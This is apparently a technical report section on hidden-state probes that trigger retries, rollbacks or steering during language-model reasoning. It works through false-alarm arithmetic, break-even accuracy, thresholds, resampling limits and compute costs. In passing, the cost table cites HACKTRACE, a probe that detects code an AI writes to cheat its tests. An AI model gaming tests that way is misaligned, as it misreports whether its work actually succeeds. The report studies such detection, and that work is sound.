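The probe's AUROC of 0.95 comes from comparing attempts at different problems, which explains its failure to pick well more simply than a lack of causal power does. Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, using 18 problems for the 3B model and 13 for the 7B model. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve.

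Starting again also looks better than repair in Theron's data. On the same problems, ordinary attempts from the beginning were right about 61% of the time for Qwen, 55% for Llama, 42% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-4. All four rates exceed the correction rates for a low rating or a written warning. The gap is probably somewhat smaller for the errors that Theron tested, since harder problems produce more errors. A restart also requires more tokens than a repair.

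How much a fresh attempt helps depends on q, the chance that it succeeds. The chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each new attempt has a 50% chance of being right, four attempts will include a right answer 94% of the time. If the chance is 10%, that falls to 34%, and a vote among the attempts will usually miss the right answer if the model tends to make the same mistake. The model therefore just repeats its faulty computation in some failures, but not all.

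In Liu's medical data, q is high for many of the failures. About 31% of Llama's wrong solutions were to questions that it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A majority vote corrects all of these errors by definition, but it corrected only 18.6% of the others.

The chance of success also depends on where the new attempt starts. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines 767 cases in which Qwen3 models made a particular mistake while searching for a plan. When the program cut the text just before the first error and sampled again, 16.5% of the continuations succeeded, so the model usually failed even when the error had been located exactly. When the program also supplied the correct version of that event, 45.4% succeeded.

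Restarting from the question gives the model a better chance if its early reasoning caused the error. Chen and colleagues' stop-and-restart controller does this, and its gains on competition maths came from fresh attempts alone. Restarting will do little for the capability gaps described in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, because q is low from the start.

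### Predicting which failures are fixable

A program would waste fewer retries if it could tell these cases apart. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried to distinguish them using token probabilities instead of hidden states. They collected 1,423 code, grade-school maths and graduate-level science problems that small reasoning models had failed at least once, and compared plain retries with four other interventions.

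One of the four raises the temperature at a single token. The others mix the model's next-token scores with those of an earlier checkpoint, from before its reasoning training. They do this at one suspicious token, at one random token or at every token. If z_S is the current model's score for a token and z_A the earlier model's, the mixed score is

0.7 · z_S + 0.3 · z_A

Mixing can change which token is most likely, while a plain retry leaves the order the same. Islah and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that a retry can't rescue a model that confidently prefers the wrong token, because sampling sometimes picks a less likely one. Retries rescued 39.6% of the problems where they expected this kind of failure. In another group, retries rescued 65.1%, so the token probabilities give some indication of where more sampling will help.

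By their count, a plain retry was enough for 43% of the problems, and no intervention they tried worked for 20%. For the remaining 37%, a retry failed at least half the time and another intervention did better by at least 5 points.

They then built a rule that chooses an intervention based on three features of the failed attempts. The features measure how widely the model's scores depart from the earlier checkpoint's, whether the departures are concentrated in one place, and how much room there is to change the choice at the most uncertain point. The rule rescued 37.3% of all the problems, and a plain retry rescued 37.2%. On the 37% of problems where another intervention did better than a plain retry, the rule raised the rescue rate from 16.3% to 28.5%, but it lowered the rate by 7.2 points on the rest.

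The gain on that subset comes partly from how the researchers defined it. They selected problems on which retries had done badly and something else had done well, so some problems were included by chance, and almost any alternative to a retry would look good on this subset. A program also can't tell in advance which problems belong to it. The tie over all the problems better indicates how the rule would perform in practice.

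Choosing the best intervention for each problem would have rescued 51.4%, so better predictions of which one will work might help. A classifier trained on the results of every intervention rescued only 37.4%. Targeting the suspicious token didn't reliably help either. Mixing at a random token instead worked better for Qwen3 models, worse for a second model family and about equally well for a third.

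When no fix is likely to work, the program can decline to answer. Liu's probe helped somewhat with this. On the 60% of medical questions where the probe was most confident, the model's accuracy was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

Hidden states may also help predict whether a correction will succeed. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma gave a second answer after judging its first, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right roughly a third of the time, whether or not the model had said the first was wrong. A probe on the hidden state just after the first answer predicted which replacements would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities together did no better than guessing. A probe this weak can't filter out many useless retries. The experiment also used only factual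 questions, which Gemma answered without written reasoning.

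## What happens when the probe raises a false alarm?

A false alarm can make the model replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a probe that catches many errors can still lower accuracy. Whether retries help overall depends on both the probe and how often the model is right on the first try.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a model gets 90% of its steps right, and a probe flags 70% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 100 are wrong, and the probe flags 70 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 right steps, so 90 of its 160 alarms, or 56%, are false.

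The share of alarms that are false rises as the model improves. With the same probe, 12.5% of alarms are false for a model that gets half its steps right, and 87.5% are false for one that gets 98% right.

False alarms also accumulate over a trace. If each correct step has a 10% chance of a false alarm and alarms are independent, a trace of ten correct steps has a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. A probe that checks every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm. At one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, a correct trace of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of being interrupted. The real figure is probably lower, because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores.

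### One retry per alarm

Let p be the share of steps that are right, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. After each alarm, the model rewrites the step once and the program keeps the new version. The rewrite repairs a wrong step with probability r and breaks a right one with probability b.

Wrong steps make up 1 − p of the total. The probe flags a share d of them, and the rewrite repairs a share r of those. Right steps work the same way in reverse, so

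change in accuracy = (1 − p)·d·r − p·f·b

If r is 0.2 and b is 0.05, repairs with the probe above add 1.4 percentage points and breakages remove 0.45, for a net gain of about 1 point. If b is 0.2 instead, breakages remove 1.8 points, for a net loss of 0.4.

The gain is zero when p equals d·r / (d·r + f·b). With b at 0.05, the break-even accuracy is 96.6%, and a more accurate model would lose accuracy with the same probe and retry. With b at 0.2, the break-even accuracy is 87.5%. The formula also works for whole answers. In Tyen and colleagues' calculation for tracking shuffled objects, the program retries everything, so d and f both equal 1, and the break-even accuracy is 86.8%.

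It may seem that b could take any value, but for one common kind of retry it can't. If the retry is a fresh sample from the same starting point, under the same settings as the original, then the two versions are interchangeable. A right version followed by a wrong one is exactly as common as a wrong one followed by a right one, so p·b = (1 − p)·r. The formula then simplifies to

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·r·(d − f)

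The gain is positive whenever the probe flags wrong versions more often than right ones. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.2, b can only be about 0.022, and the gain is 1.2 points. But the difference in flagging rates has to hold among versions of the same step. A probe that only detects hard steps flags right and wrong versions equally often, so its retries waste compute without changing accuracy.

A false alarm does net damage mainly when the retry is worse than the original, which is common in practice. The original may be generated at temperature zero and the retry at a higher temperature. The program may tell the model that its answer is wrong when it isn't, as in Piotrowski and colleagues' forced corrections, or it may steer the hidden states and disrupt reasoning that was going well.

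### Retrying until the probe is silent

The program can also keep drawing new versions of a step until one raises no alarm. Suppose the attempts are independent. An attempt is right and passes with probability p(1 − f), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The program always ends on an attempt that passed, so

accuracy = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

For the same model and probe, the chance that an accepted step is correct is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.03), or 96.4%. An attempt passes 84% of the time, so the program makes 1 / 0.84 = 1.19 attempts per step on average. Over ten steps, the chance of an error-free trace rises from 35% to about 70%.

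Dividing the right attempts that pass by the wrong ones makes it easier to see what matters:

odds of being right = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − f) / (1 − d)]

The model's original odds are 9 to 1, and the probe triples them to 27 to 1. Changing the false-alarm rate has little effect on the second factor as long as f is small, while changing the share of misses, 1 − d, has a large one:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Attempts per step |
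|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 96.6% | 1.13 |
| 70% | 10% | 96.4% | 1.19 |
| 70% | 30% | 95.5% | 1.52 |
| 85% | 10% | 98.2% | 1.21 |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 1.23 |

False alarms mostly add attempts, whereas misses limit accuracy however many retries are allowed, because the program stops as soon as a wrong step passes.

This all depends on the attempts at a step being independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the model always makes the same kind of mistake on 5% of steps and gets 94.7% of the others right, so that its accuracy before retries is still 90%. On that 5%, the program keeps retrying until the probe misses the error, which takes 3.3 attempts on average. Overall accuracy after retries is then 93.3%, compared with 96.4% with independent attempts, and the average step takes 1.26 attempts. If all the model's errors were of this kind, retrying would add a third to the number of attempts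 and correct nothing, and the probe would eventually pass every error it had flagged.

False alarms can also repeat on the same step, and then they can reduce accuracy as well as waste compute. Suppose the right way to do a step is unusual, and the probe flags it 90% of the time but flags the common mistake only 30% of the time. If the model takes the right way in 70% of attempts, retrying until the probe is silent lowers accuracy on that step from 70% to 25%. The average rates d and f can look good even if this happens on a minority of steps.

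### The limit on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same ceiling in code generation, using a model that writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests. In this report's terms, their "false positives" are misses, their "soundness" is the detection rate d, and their "completeness" is 1 − f. Their tests never reject a correct program, so false alarms do not affect their results.

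One study used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the imperfect check, and much larger test suites to judge whether programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. In many cases a weak model couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

The problem gets worse with each attempt. In their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests catch 75% of wrong programs. These values imply that 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right. Most of the easy tasks are finished after that, so 83% of the remaining ones are hard. Only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are right, and only 42% of those accepted on the third. Unlimited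 retries would raise accuracy from 56% to about 72%, but from the third attempt on, most accepted programs are wrong.

If a wrong program does harm, a system that resamples programs should give up early. In experiments with 200 samples per task, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for each of four Llama and Code Llama models. Their calculation ignores the compute used by each attempt.

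Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that HumanEval's ordinary tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. So a detection rate measured on one model can be badly wrong for its successor.

The ceiling formula also predicts measured gains fairly well. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) paired 12 models as solvers and checkers in every combination. They subtracted the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were correct, then compared the difference with the gain from allowing up to ten attempts. The match was much closer at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited retries.

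In tests by Lu and colleagues, models gained least from checking their own answers. One explanation they offer is that reasoning models already check themselves while solving, which leaves fewer easy errors for a second check. Qwen3 models checked themselves in 96% of outputs. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or models of the same family had written. A probe may share this weakness because it reads the states of the model that made the mistake, but the tests used written verdicts rather than probes.

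### How small scoring errors add up

A program can use the probe's score without a threshold by making higher-scoring continuations more likely. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* analyses the simplest version, in which the program picks each continuation with probability proportional to the model's own probability times a score. The score estimates the chance that the text so far, including that continuation, will lead to a right answer. If every score were exact, this method would produce right answers in the same proportions as the model's own right answers.

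Small scoring errors can distort the output over a long text. In one example, a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is right if it contains no *c*. The scores are exact except that text ending in *a* is scored too high by a small fraction ε. With ε at 0.1, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, that adds about two *a*'s, which ordinary random variation would hide. Over 10,000 letters, it adds about 240, nearly five times the typical variation, so the distribution of outputs barely overlaps the intended one. The distortion grows with ε times the square root of the length.

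In another example, the scores lag by one step, so the program learns whether a step was good only after writing the next one. Such scores could still help a program that can go back, but they don't help one that only moves forward.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which backtracks at random instead of after an alarm. At each move, the program either adds a step or deletes the latest one, using these weights:

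- For adding a particular step, the weight is the model's probability of that step times the score of the longer text.
- For deleting the latest step, the weight is the score of the current text.

Suppose the current text has a 22% chance of success. The model continues with step x 70% of the time, which gives a 10% chance of success, and with step y 30% of the time, which gives 50%. With exact scores, the weights are 0.22 for going back, 0.07 for x and 0.15 for y. The program goes back half the time, and this is always so with exact scores, because a text's chance of success equals the average over its continuations. (These figures are invented.)

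Now suppose the scorer underrates y and gives it 0.25, a mild false alarm. The program chooses y 21% of the time instead of 34%. But after it writes y, deleting it has a weight of only 0.25, while the continuations of y still have a total weight of 0.5, so the program goes back from y a third of the time instead of half. Over a long run, these two effects cancel, and the proportions of finished answers depend only on the scores of those answers, not on errors in scoring the intermediate steps.

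The main guarantee requires that the program can check finished answers exactly and that every score for unfinished text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true chance of success. For solutions of H steps, the program then needs on the order of H²·(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come as close as desired to the right proportions. Because the program must run again whenever a run stops on unfinished text, the total is about H³ moves, or H² with a refinement. For 50 steps, H² is 2,500 moves, compared with 50 for a program that never goes back.

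A second guarantee doesn't require an exact check of the final answer and assumes only that the scoring errors are bounded on average. It is weaker, ensuring only that the program won't make typical good answers too much rarer than they should be. Its bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of H.

Current probes don't clearly meet these conditions. An alarm that rules out a correct step in effect gives it a score of zero, which isn't within any fixed factor of the true value. Overconfidence about reasoning that has already gone wrong is just as bad. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the 8B probe gave most such traces at least a 50% chance of success when their real chance was 10% or less. That is an error of at least a factor of five, which becomes 625 when raised to the fourth power.

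The experiments are small, and none involves long reasoning. In one, a language model completed Botta and colleagues' bracket strings from an unusual 16-symbol opening. No setting of the two rival methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at a similar number of model calls. In another, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, guided by a small network trained on its hidden states. An exact check ensured that every counted output was valid, so the experiment compared variety. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the correct distribution, with an error of 70 versus 92 for the forward-only method, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object and the number of distinct cases.

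These programs also stopped at the first finished answer, which is faster, but the proof doesn't cover it. VGB mostly needed more compute than the other methods, but on an artificial task with delayed scores it found a correct answer sooner, and its advantage grew with length.

### Harm in a medical model

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measures both the benefits and the harms of a probe that intervenes during generation. One component, SingProbe-Med, monitors AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model, for mistakes such as wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for the patient.

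At every token, the probe gives four scores. They estimate whether the text makes a clinically important claim, whether the answer is heading towards harm, whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens, and whether an error has just become apparent. The program intervenes only if the first score is high enough and the harm score is either high, or moderate with a warning from one of the two error scores.

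SingProbe-Med steers the rest of the answer instead of deleting or resampling text. To do this, it uses a copy of the model that Ant Group trained to make medical mistakes. It takes the 50 tokens the original model rates highest and lowers the ratings of those the copy favours. A bounded version steers for at most 64 tokens, but more strongly and with 100 candidate tokens instead of 50.

The researchers compared answers to the same prompts with and without intervention, and had each rated as an error, safe or uncertain:

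| Outcome | Full steering | 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous answers that became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| The same, where the program intervened | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| Safe answers that became erroneous or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| The same, where the program intervened | 6.8% | 9.3% |

The overall rates and the rates after an intervention together imply that the program intervened on about 83% of the erroneous answers and 27% of the safe ones. False alarms were therefore not rare, but the overall harm to safe answers is small because most interventions on them did no harm.

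The net effect depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. The table gives the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, leaving out answers that started as uncertain:

| Answers with errors before intervention | Full steering | 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.4 | +4.6 |
| 30% | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| 20% | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 10% | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 5% | −1.1 | −1.8 |

Full steering breaks even when 12.8% of answers contain errors, and the bounded version breaks even at 17.8%. A user who cares mainly about avoiding errors might also count as a gain the further 12% of erroneous answers that became uncertain. Even if every damaged safe answer became an error, full steering would reduce the number of errors whenever more than about 7% of answers contained one.

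The detector's precision depends on how common harmful cases are. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, 92% of its alarms were correct, but the reported rates imply that about 70% of the test cases were harmful. If only 10% were harmful, about 36% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it also reduces detections. SingProbe-Med's combined harm score detected 51.7% of harmful answers when the threshold allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, 32.4% at 5% and 12.0% at 1%.

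That can still be a good trade. In the case where 10% of answers contain errors, full steering loses 0.4 points. If steering repaired and broke flagged answers at the same rates as before, these three thresholds would instead give gains of about 0.18, 0.19 and 0.12 points. They would avoid the loss but also give up most of the benefit of steering.

For a single retry, the break-even formula applied earlier to Theron's results also gives the best threshold. With a well-calibrated error score, the program should act when the score exceeds

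b / (r + b)

When r is 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 if b is 0.05 and 0.5 if b is 0.2. A riskier retry needs a higher threshold, so one probe may need different thresholds for rechecking, rewriting and steering.

For repeated retries, the best threshold depends on how many attempts the program is allowed. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formulas for accuracy and number of attempts as above and tracks how both change with the threshold. A program allowed few attempts has to accept nearly all of them, so its accuracy depends on how well the score identifies the very worst ones. A program allowed many can accept only the highest-scoring attempts, so its accuracy depends on whether those are right. Two probes that perform identically with few attempts can perform very differently with many, so results at one retry don't predict results at twenty. Dorner and colleagues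 confirmed this with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500.

### Adding a second gate

A program can also require two signals to agree before it acts. If two independent probes each had a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the program would act on 49% of wrong steps but only 1% of right ones. With r and b both at 0.2, the earlier loss of 0.4 points would become a gain of 0.8 points.

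Two probes on the same hidden states are unlikely to be independent, and if they always agreed, the second would add nothing. Iyengar measured how often errors overlapped among eight language models judging finished answers. On MATH-500, a third of wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of relying on one reduced false alarms from 6.9% to 4.5% but raised misses from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, voting reduced both.

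A gate works best when it checks something different from what the error probe checks. SingProbe-Med's first score indicates whether the text makes a clinical claim, which has little to do with whether the claim is right. Adding it raised the AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.853, but kept the program from interfering outside medicine. Without a gate, constant steering lowered the model's score on AIME from 66.7% to 60.0%. With the full rule, the program never intervened on AIME or on four other general benchmarks, so those scores didn't change. The entropy requirement in Latent Phase-Shift Rollback has a similar purpose.

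### Keeping the original as a fallback

When the probe triggers a retry, the program can score the new version too and keep the original unless the new one scores better.

Suppose r and b are both 0.2, and the program replaces the original only if the retry raises no alarm. The probe passes 90% of right retries, so repairs fall from 1.4 to 1.26 points. It passes only 30% of wrong retries, so breakages fall from 1.8 to 0.54 points. The net effect changes from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.7. This check requires one more probe reading.

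When the retry is a fresh sample from the same distribution, this rule makes no difference on average. Two versions that both raise an alarm are equally likely to be right, so the rule prevents as many repairs as breakages. It helps when retries are worse than the original.

The calculation assumes that the probe scores the retry independently of the original. If the probe tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, the program will favor retries that contain that mistake. Goel and colleagues' regenerated steps showed that a step can score better without being better.

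### Limiting the number of retries

The probe will flag some correct steps on every try, and a program without a retry limit could get stuck on one. A limit does little harm if false alarms are independent. In the running example, only 0.4% of steps would then raise an alarm three times in a row.

What the program does at the limit matters more. Iyengar gives the accuracy when it returns nothing after N rejected attempts:

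[p(1 − f) / A] · [1 − (1 − A)^N]

where A is the chance that an attempt passes. In the running example, A is 0.84, so accuracy is 81.0% with one attempt, 94.0% with two and 96.0% with three. With one attempt, the probe makes a 90% model worse, because every false alarm throws away a right step and nothing replaces it.

The same thing happened with a software agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of issues in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a language model had to approve each solution with a score of at least 0.5. With this checker, Iyengar's planning method used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Declining to answer may still be right where errors are serious, but then the program should count the discarded right answers as a loss.

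Lu and colleagues' program kept its last attempt if the checker rejected all ten. That avoids returning nothing, but the last attempt is no better than the others. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) stores the rejected versions of each step and draws one at random, weighting each by w / (1 − w), where w is its acceptance score between 0 and 1. If two versions have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the program picks the higher-scoring one 80% of the time. A mistakenly low score can then make a correct step less likely to be picked without ruling it out.

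### Recalibrating for new material

A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of problems may give a much higher rate on another. Zhang and colleagues' probe, for example, was well calibrated on MATH but poorly calibrated on AIME.

The threshold also has to change with the model. Iyengar compared the wrong MATH-500 answers of two Llama 3.1 models under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened under only nine, which is what chance would produce.

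To reset a threshold, researchers run the model on new problems with known answers, collect the probe's scores on correct steps, and choose the value that only 5% of those scores exceed. The standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 correct steps and about 0.7 with 1,000. Steps from the same trace tend to resemble one another, so the labeled steps should come from many problems.

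Average error rates can hide differences between problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, the checker was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones, so a single pair of error rates gave poor forecasts. Iyengar's method came within 0.3 points of the best possible choice of thresholds with rates that varied by issue, but fell 2.4 points short with a single pair.

Recalibration also can't fix a probe that no longer distinguishes correct reasoning from errors. If its AUROC on the new problems is close to 0.5, any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% will catch only about 5% of the errors.

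## What do the retries cost, and would the compute do more elsewhere?

A trigger costs compute in three ways. The program has to read the hidden states, act on alarms, and keep the probe working as models and tasks change. Reading is usually cheap, so the running cost depends mostly on how often the probe raises an alarm and how much text the model then rewrites. For a trace that normally takes T tokens,

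total tokens = T + a · r

where a is the average number of alarms per trace and r is the average number of tokens regenerated per alarm.

Suppose a trace takes 10,000 tokens. If the program raises two alarms and rewrites a 400-token step after each, it adds 800 tokens, or 8%. Drawing four versions of each flagged step instead adds 3,200 tokens, or 32%. Now suppose the program restarts from the question after an alarm, and 40% of traces trigger one alarm just as they finish. The restarts then add 4,000 tokens per trace on average, or 40%. If the same alarms came after 1,000 tokens, the restarts would add only 4%.

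The formula assumes that the new text is as long as the old. This assumption fails for Latent Phase-Shift Rollback, which used about three times as many tokens as ordinary decoding although its rollbacks deleted only one or two tokens per problem. Gupta and Kumar report that the overhead can reach ten times an ordinary attempt on problems with many rollbacks. They suggest capping the number of rollbacks but didn't test a cap.

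Dividing the extra tokens per problem by the net gain in accuracy gives the number of tokens used for each extra right answer. If restarts add 4,000 tokens per problem and raise accuracy by 5 points, each extra right answer takes 80,000 tokens, or eight full attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The controller in *Beyond the Trace* used close to eight attempts per extra right answer on gpt-oss-20b, where 0.4 extra attempts per problem raised accuracy by about 5 points.

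### Reading the hidden states

A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries needs about 4,096 multiplications, while an 8B model needs about 8 billion to produce one token. Copying the hidden state and starting the extra calculation add some time, but the measured overhead is still small. One of the measurements comes from *HACKTRACE* (2026), which reads hidden states to detect code written to cheat its tests.

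| System | What it reads | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Phase-Shift Rollback | One layer at every token | 0.08% per forward pass |
| *HACKTRACE* | 22 layers at every token | 0.011 ms on a 25.5 ms token, plus 0.20 ms per score |
| SingProbe | Three layers at every token | 0.18% to 0.47% per token |
| SingProbe-Med | Four scores at every token | About 0.06 s on a 37.3 s answer |

The figure for Latent Phase-Shift Rollback seems to cover only the hook that copies the hidden state. The published algorithm also computes the entropy at every token, which by a rough estimate would add about 7% to the arithmetic. Computing it only after the hidden state reverses direction could avoid most of that addition.

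The overhead also depends on how often the program computes a score. Based on the *HACKTRACE* timings, scoring every token would add about 0.8%, and scoring once per 400-token step about 0.04%. Memory can be a larger concern on a busy server. The trained classifiers in that study keep two layers' hidden states for up to 600 tokens, which takes 9.8 MB per request, or nearly 10 GB for 1,000 simultaneous requests. A version that keeps only a running average and the last token needs 0.36 MB per request.

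The most realistic test is Ant Group's, because it measures a server handling several requests at once. The company added SingProbe to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models. It timed prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens, with between 1 and 32 requests running together. The probe's overhead drifted up from 0.18% for one request to about 0.45% for 32, though Ant Group concludes that it doesn't grow with load. Running the probe on the prompt as well delayed the first token by about 1% to 2%.

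Monitoring the text with a separate model takes much longer than probing the generating model's hidden states. *AERIC* (2026) compares the two approaches for detecting harmful dialogue, using answers of up to 64 tokens from Qwen3-8B. Generating and monitoring an answer took 1.2 seconds with a probe, 2.1 seconds with a 4B guard model and 3.0 to 3.7 seconds with two larger guard models.

Process reward models have the same disadvantage. A 7B reward model that reads everything an 8B model writes nearly doubles the total arithmetic. It adds less to the waiting time, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

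### Scoring finished attempts

The saving is easiest to see when a program scores several complete solutions and keeps the best. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) store the last layer's hidden state at the end of each step as the model writes. A transformer with about 2 million parameters then turns the stored states into one score per solution. They trained it to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, so it can't succeed just by recognising hard problems.

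The scorer is about 3,500 times smaller than a 7B process reward model and reads at most 100 vectors per solution instead of every token, so scoring a solution takes about 100,000 times less arithmetic. It nearly matched the 7B reward model at choosing among eight solutions by Qwen3 models to grade-school maths problems. The reward model was better on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

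Replacing a 7B reward model with HSRM would reduce the compute needed to score solutions, but not to write them. The freed compute would let an 8B model write nearly twice as many solutions, but the extra solutions help little. In Li and Zhu's tests, going from 8 to 16 solutions changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.1 points, and going to 64 never added more than 1.2 points.

Simple scores that need no training are also hard to beat. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with scores such as total token probability and solution length, using the best simple score for each of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. HSRM won 12, tied 2 and lost 2, and its largest lead was 2.4 points. The comparison favours the simple scores, because a user would have to choose one in advance.

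Their results also suggest that waiting gives a better signal. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the AUROC between attempts at the same problem was 0.67 when HSRM read the whole trace and 0.88 when it read only the answer written after the thinking. Li and Zhu suggest that states during the thinking may reflect mistakes the model later corrects. But by the time the better signal is available, the program has already spent the compute for the whole attempt.

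### Why fewer tokens can still mean a longer wait

With majority voting, a model can generate all the attempts in parallel. A graphics processor has to load the model's weights for every token, but it can use each load for several attempts. A vote over 16 attempts therefore takes longer than one attempt, but usually much less than 16 times as long, provided that the attempts' caches all fit in memory. A retry can't start until the probe triggers it, so each retry adds to the total time.

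*DoubtLess* (2026), which presents a method for shortening reasoning, reports that a 32B model took an average of 156 seconds per problem on one fast processor. A restart at the end of such an attempt would extend the wait to more than five minutes. If 30% of problems needed a restart, the average wait would rise by only 30%, but the wait for those problems would double. Rewriting a 400-token step at 25.5 milliseconds per token would take about 10 seconds, and Gupta and Kumar's one-token rollback took about 0.01 seconds.

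SingProbe-Med shows that acting on a probe's output can take much longer than reading it. Running the second copy of the medical model throughout an answer raised the average time from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds. Ant Group estimates that limiting the second copy to one 64-token window would lower the average to about 39.2 seconds and keep most of the corrections.

Token counts also don't account for the effect of length. Each new token is computed using all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more compute. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) finds that ordinary decoding slows rapidly as the reasoning budget grows, while a method that regularly replaces its reasoning with a short summary keeps a steady speed. Rewriting 400 tokens near the end of a long trace therefore takes more compute than rewriting 400 near the start. One long attempt can also take more compute than several short ones with the same total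 number of tokens.

Backtracking complicates serving too. A server usually computes the next token for many users in one pass. If it rolls back one user's text, the other requests can continue, but the server has to handle that user's shortened cache, and any extra samples compete for memory. If the probe's score isn't ready before the next pass starts, the server will generate tokens it may have to delete. Ant Group's serving test covers reading the hidden states but not rollback.

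Backtracking is also harder when the user sees the text as it is written. The program can delete text from the cache, but the user may have already read it or acted on it. Holding back the latest 64 tokens would give the probe time to react, but would delay the text by about 1.6 seconds at the speed above. A product that shows only the final answer can rewrite its hidden reasoning freely, and the user notices only the wait. That wait can be long even without retries because the model has to write a long trace in sequence, as *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out.

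### Comparisons at equal compute

A retry method should beat other uses of the same compute, not just a single ordinary attempt. Only some of the studies make that comparison:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Probe's pick against a vote over the same 3, 8 or 12 attempts | Vote ahead in five of six cases, tied in one |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | Voting after a low score against ordinary voting, same number of samples | Low-score trigger ahead, mainly at small budgets |
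| Kingetsu and colleagues | Ten-token gate against a vote over four attempts, similar token counts | Gate slightly ahead on easier problems, behind on harder ones |
| Wu and colleagues | Test-guided rollback against restarts, same token limit | Rollback ahead, without a hidden-state probe |
| Gupta and Kumar | Rollback against a vote over 16 attempts, with over five times the tokens | Rollback ahead on MATH-500, behind on GSM8K |
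| Li and Zhu | No majority vote | No comparison |

The first two rows are consistent, because a probe that mostly measures difficulty can still identify which problems need more attempts. Using the probe for this also takes much less compute than sampling. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, agreement among five sampled solutions predicted the 3B model's errors less well than the probe did (an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.95) and required five times the generation compute.

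Gupta and Kumar did not compare Latent Phase-Shift Rollback with a vote over three attempts by the same model, which would have used about as many tokens. They tested three-attempt voting only with a 70B model. A single ordinary attempt of the same length would be another useful control.

The 8B model with rollbacks scored 44.0% on MATH-500, while a single attempt by the 70B model scored 35.2% in the paper's own test. Published results put the 70B model at about 41%. If the 70B model's answers were as long as the 8B model's ordinary ones, it used about three times as much arithmetic as the rollback method. Rollback would then be the better use of compute, if its reported accuracy holds up.

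Majority voting needs at least three attempts to be a real alternative, because two answers can only agree or tie. A restart rule that uses little compute should therefore be compared with letting each attempt run longer or finding a better way to extract the answer. In *Beyond the Trace*, extracting answers from unfinished attempts helped gpt-oss-20b more than any restart policy did.

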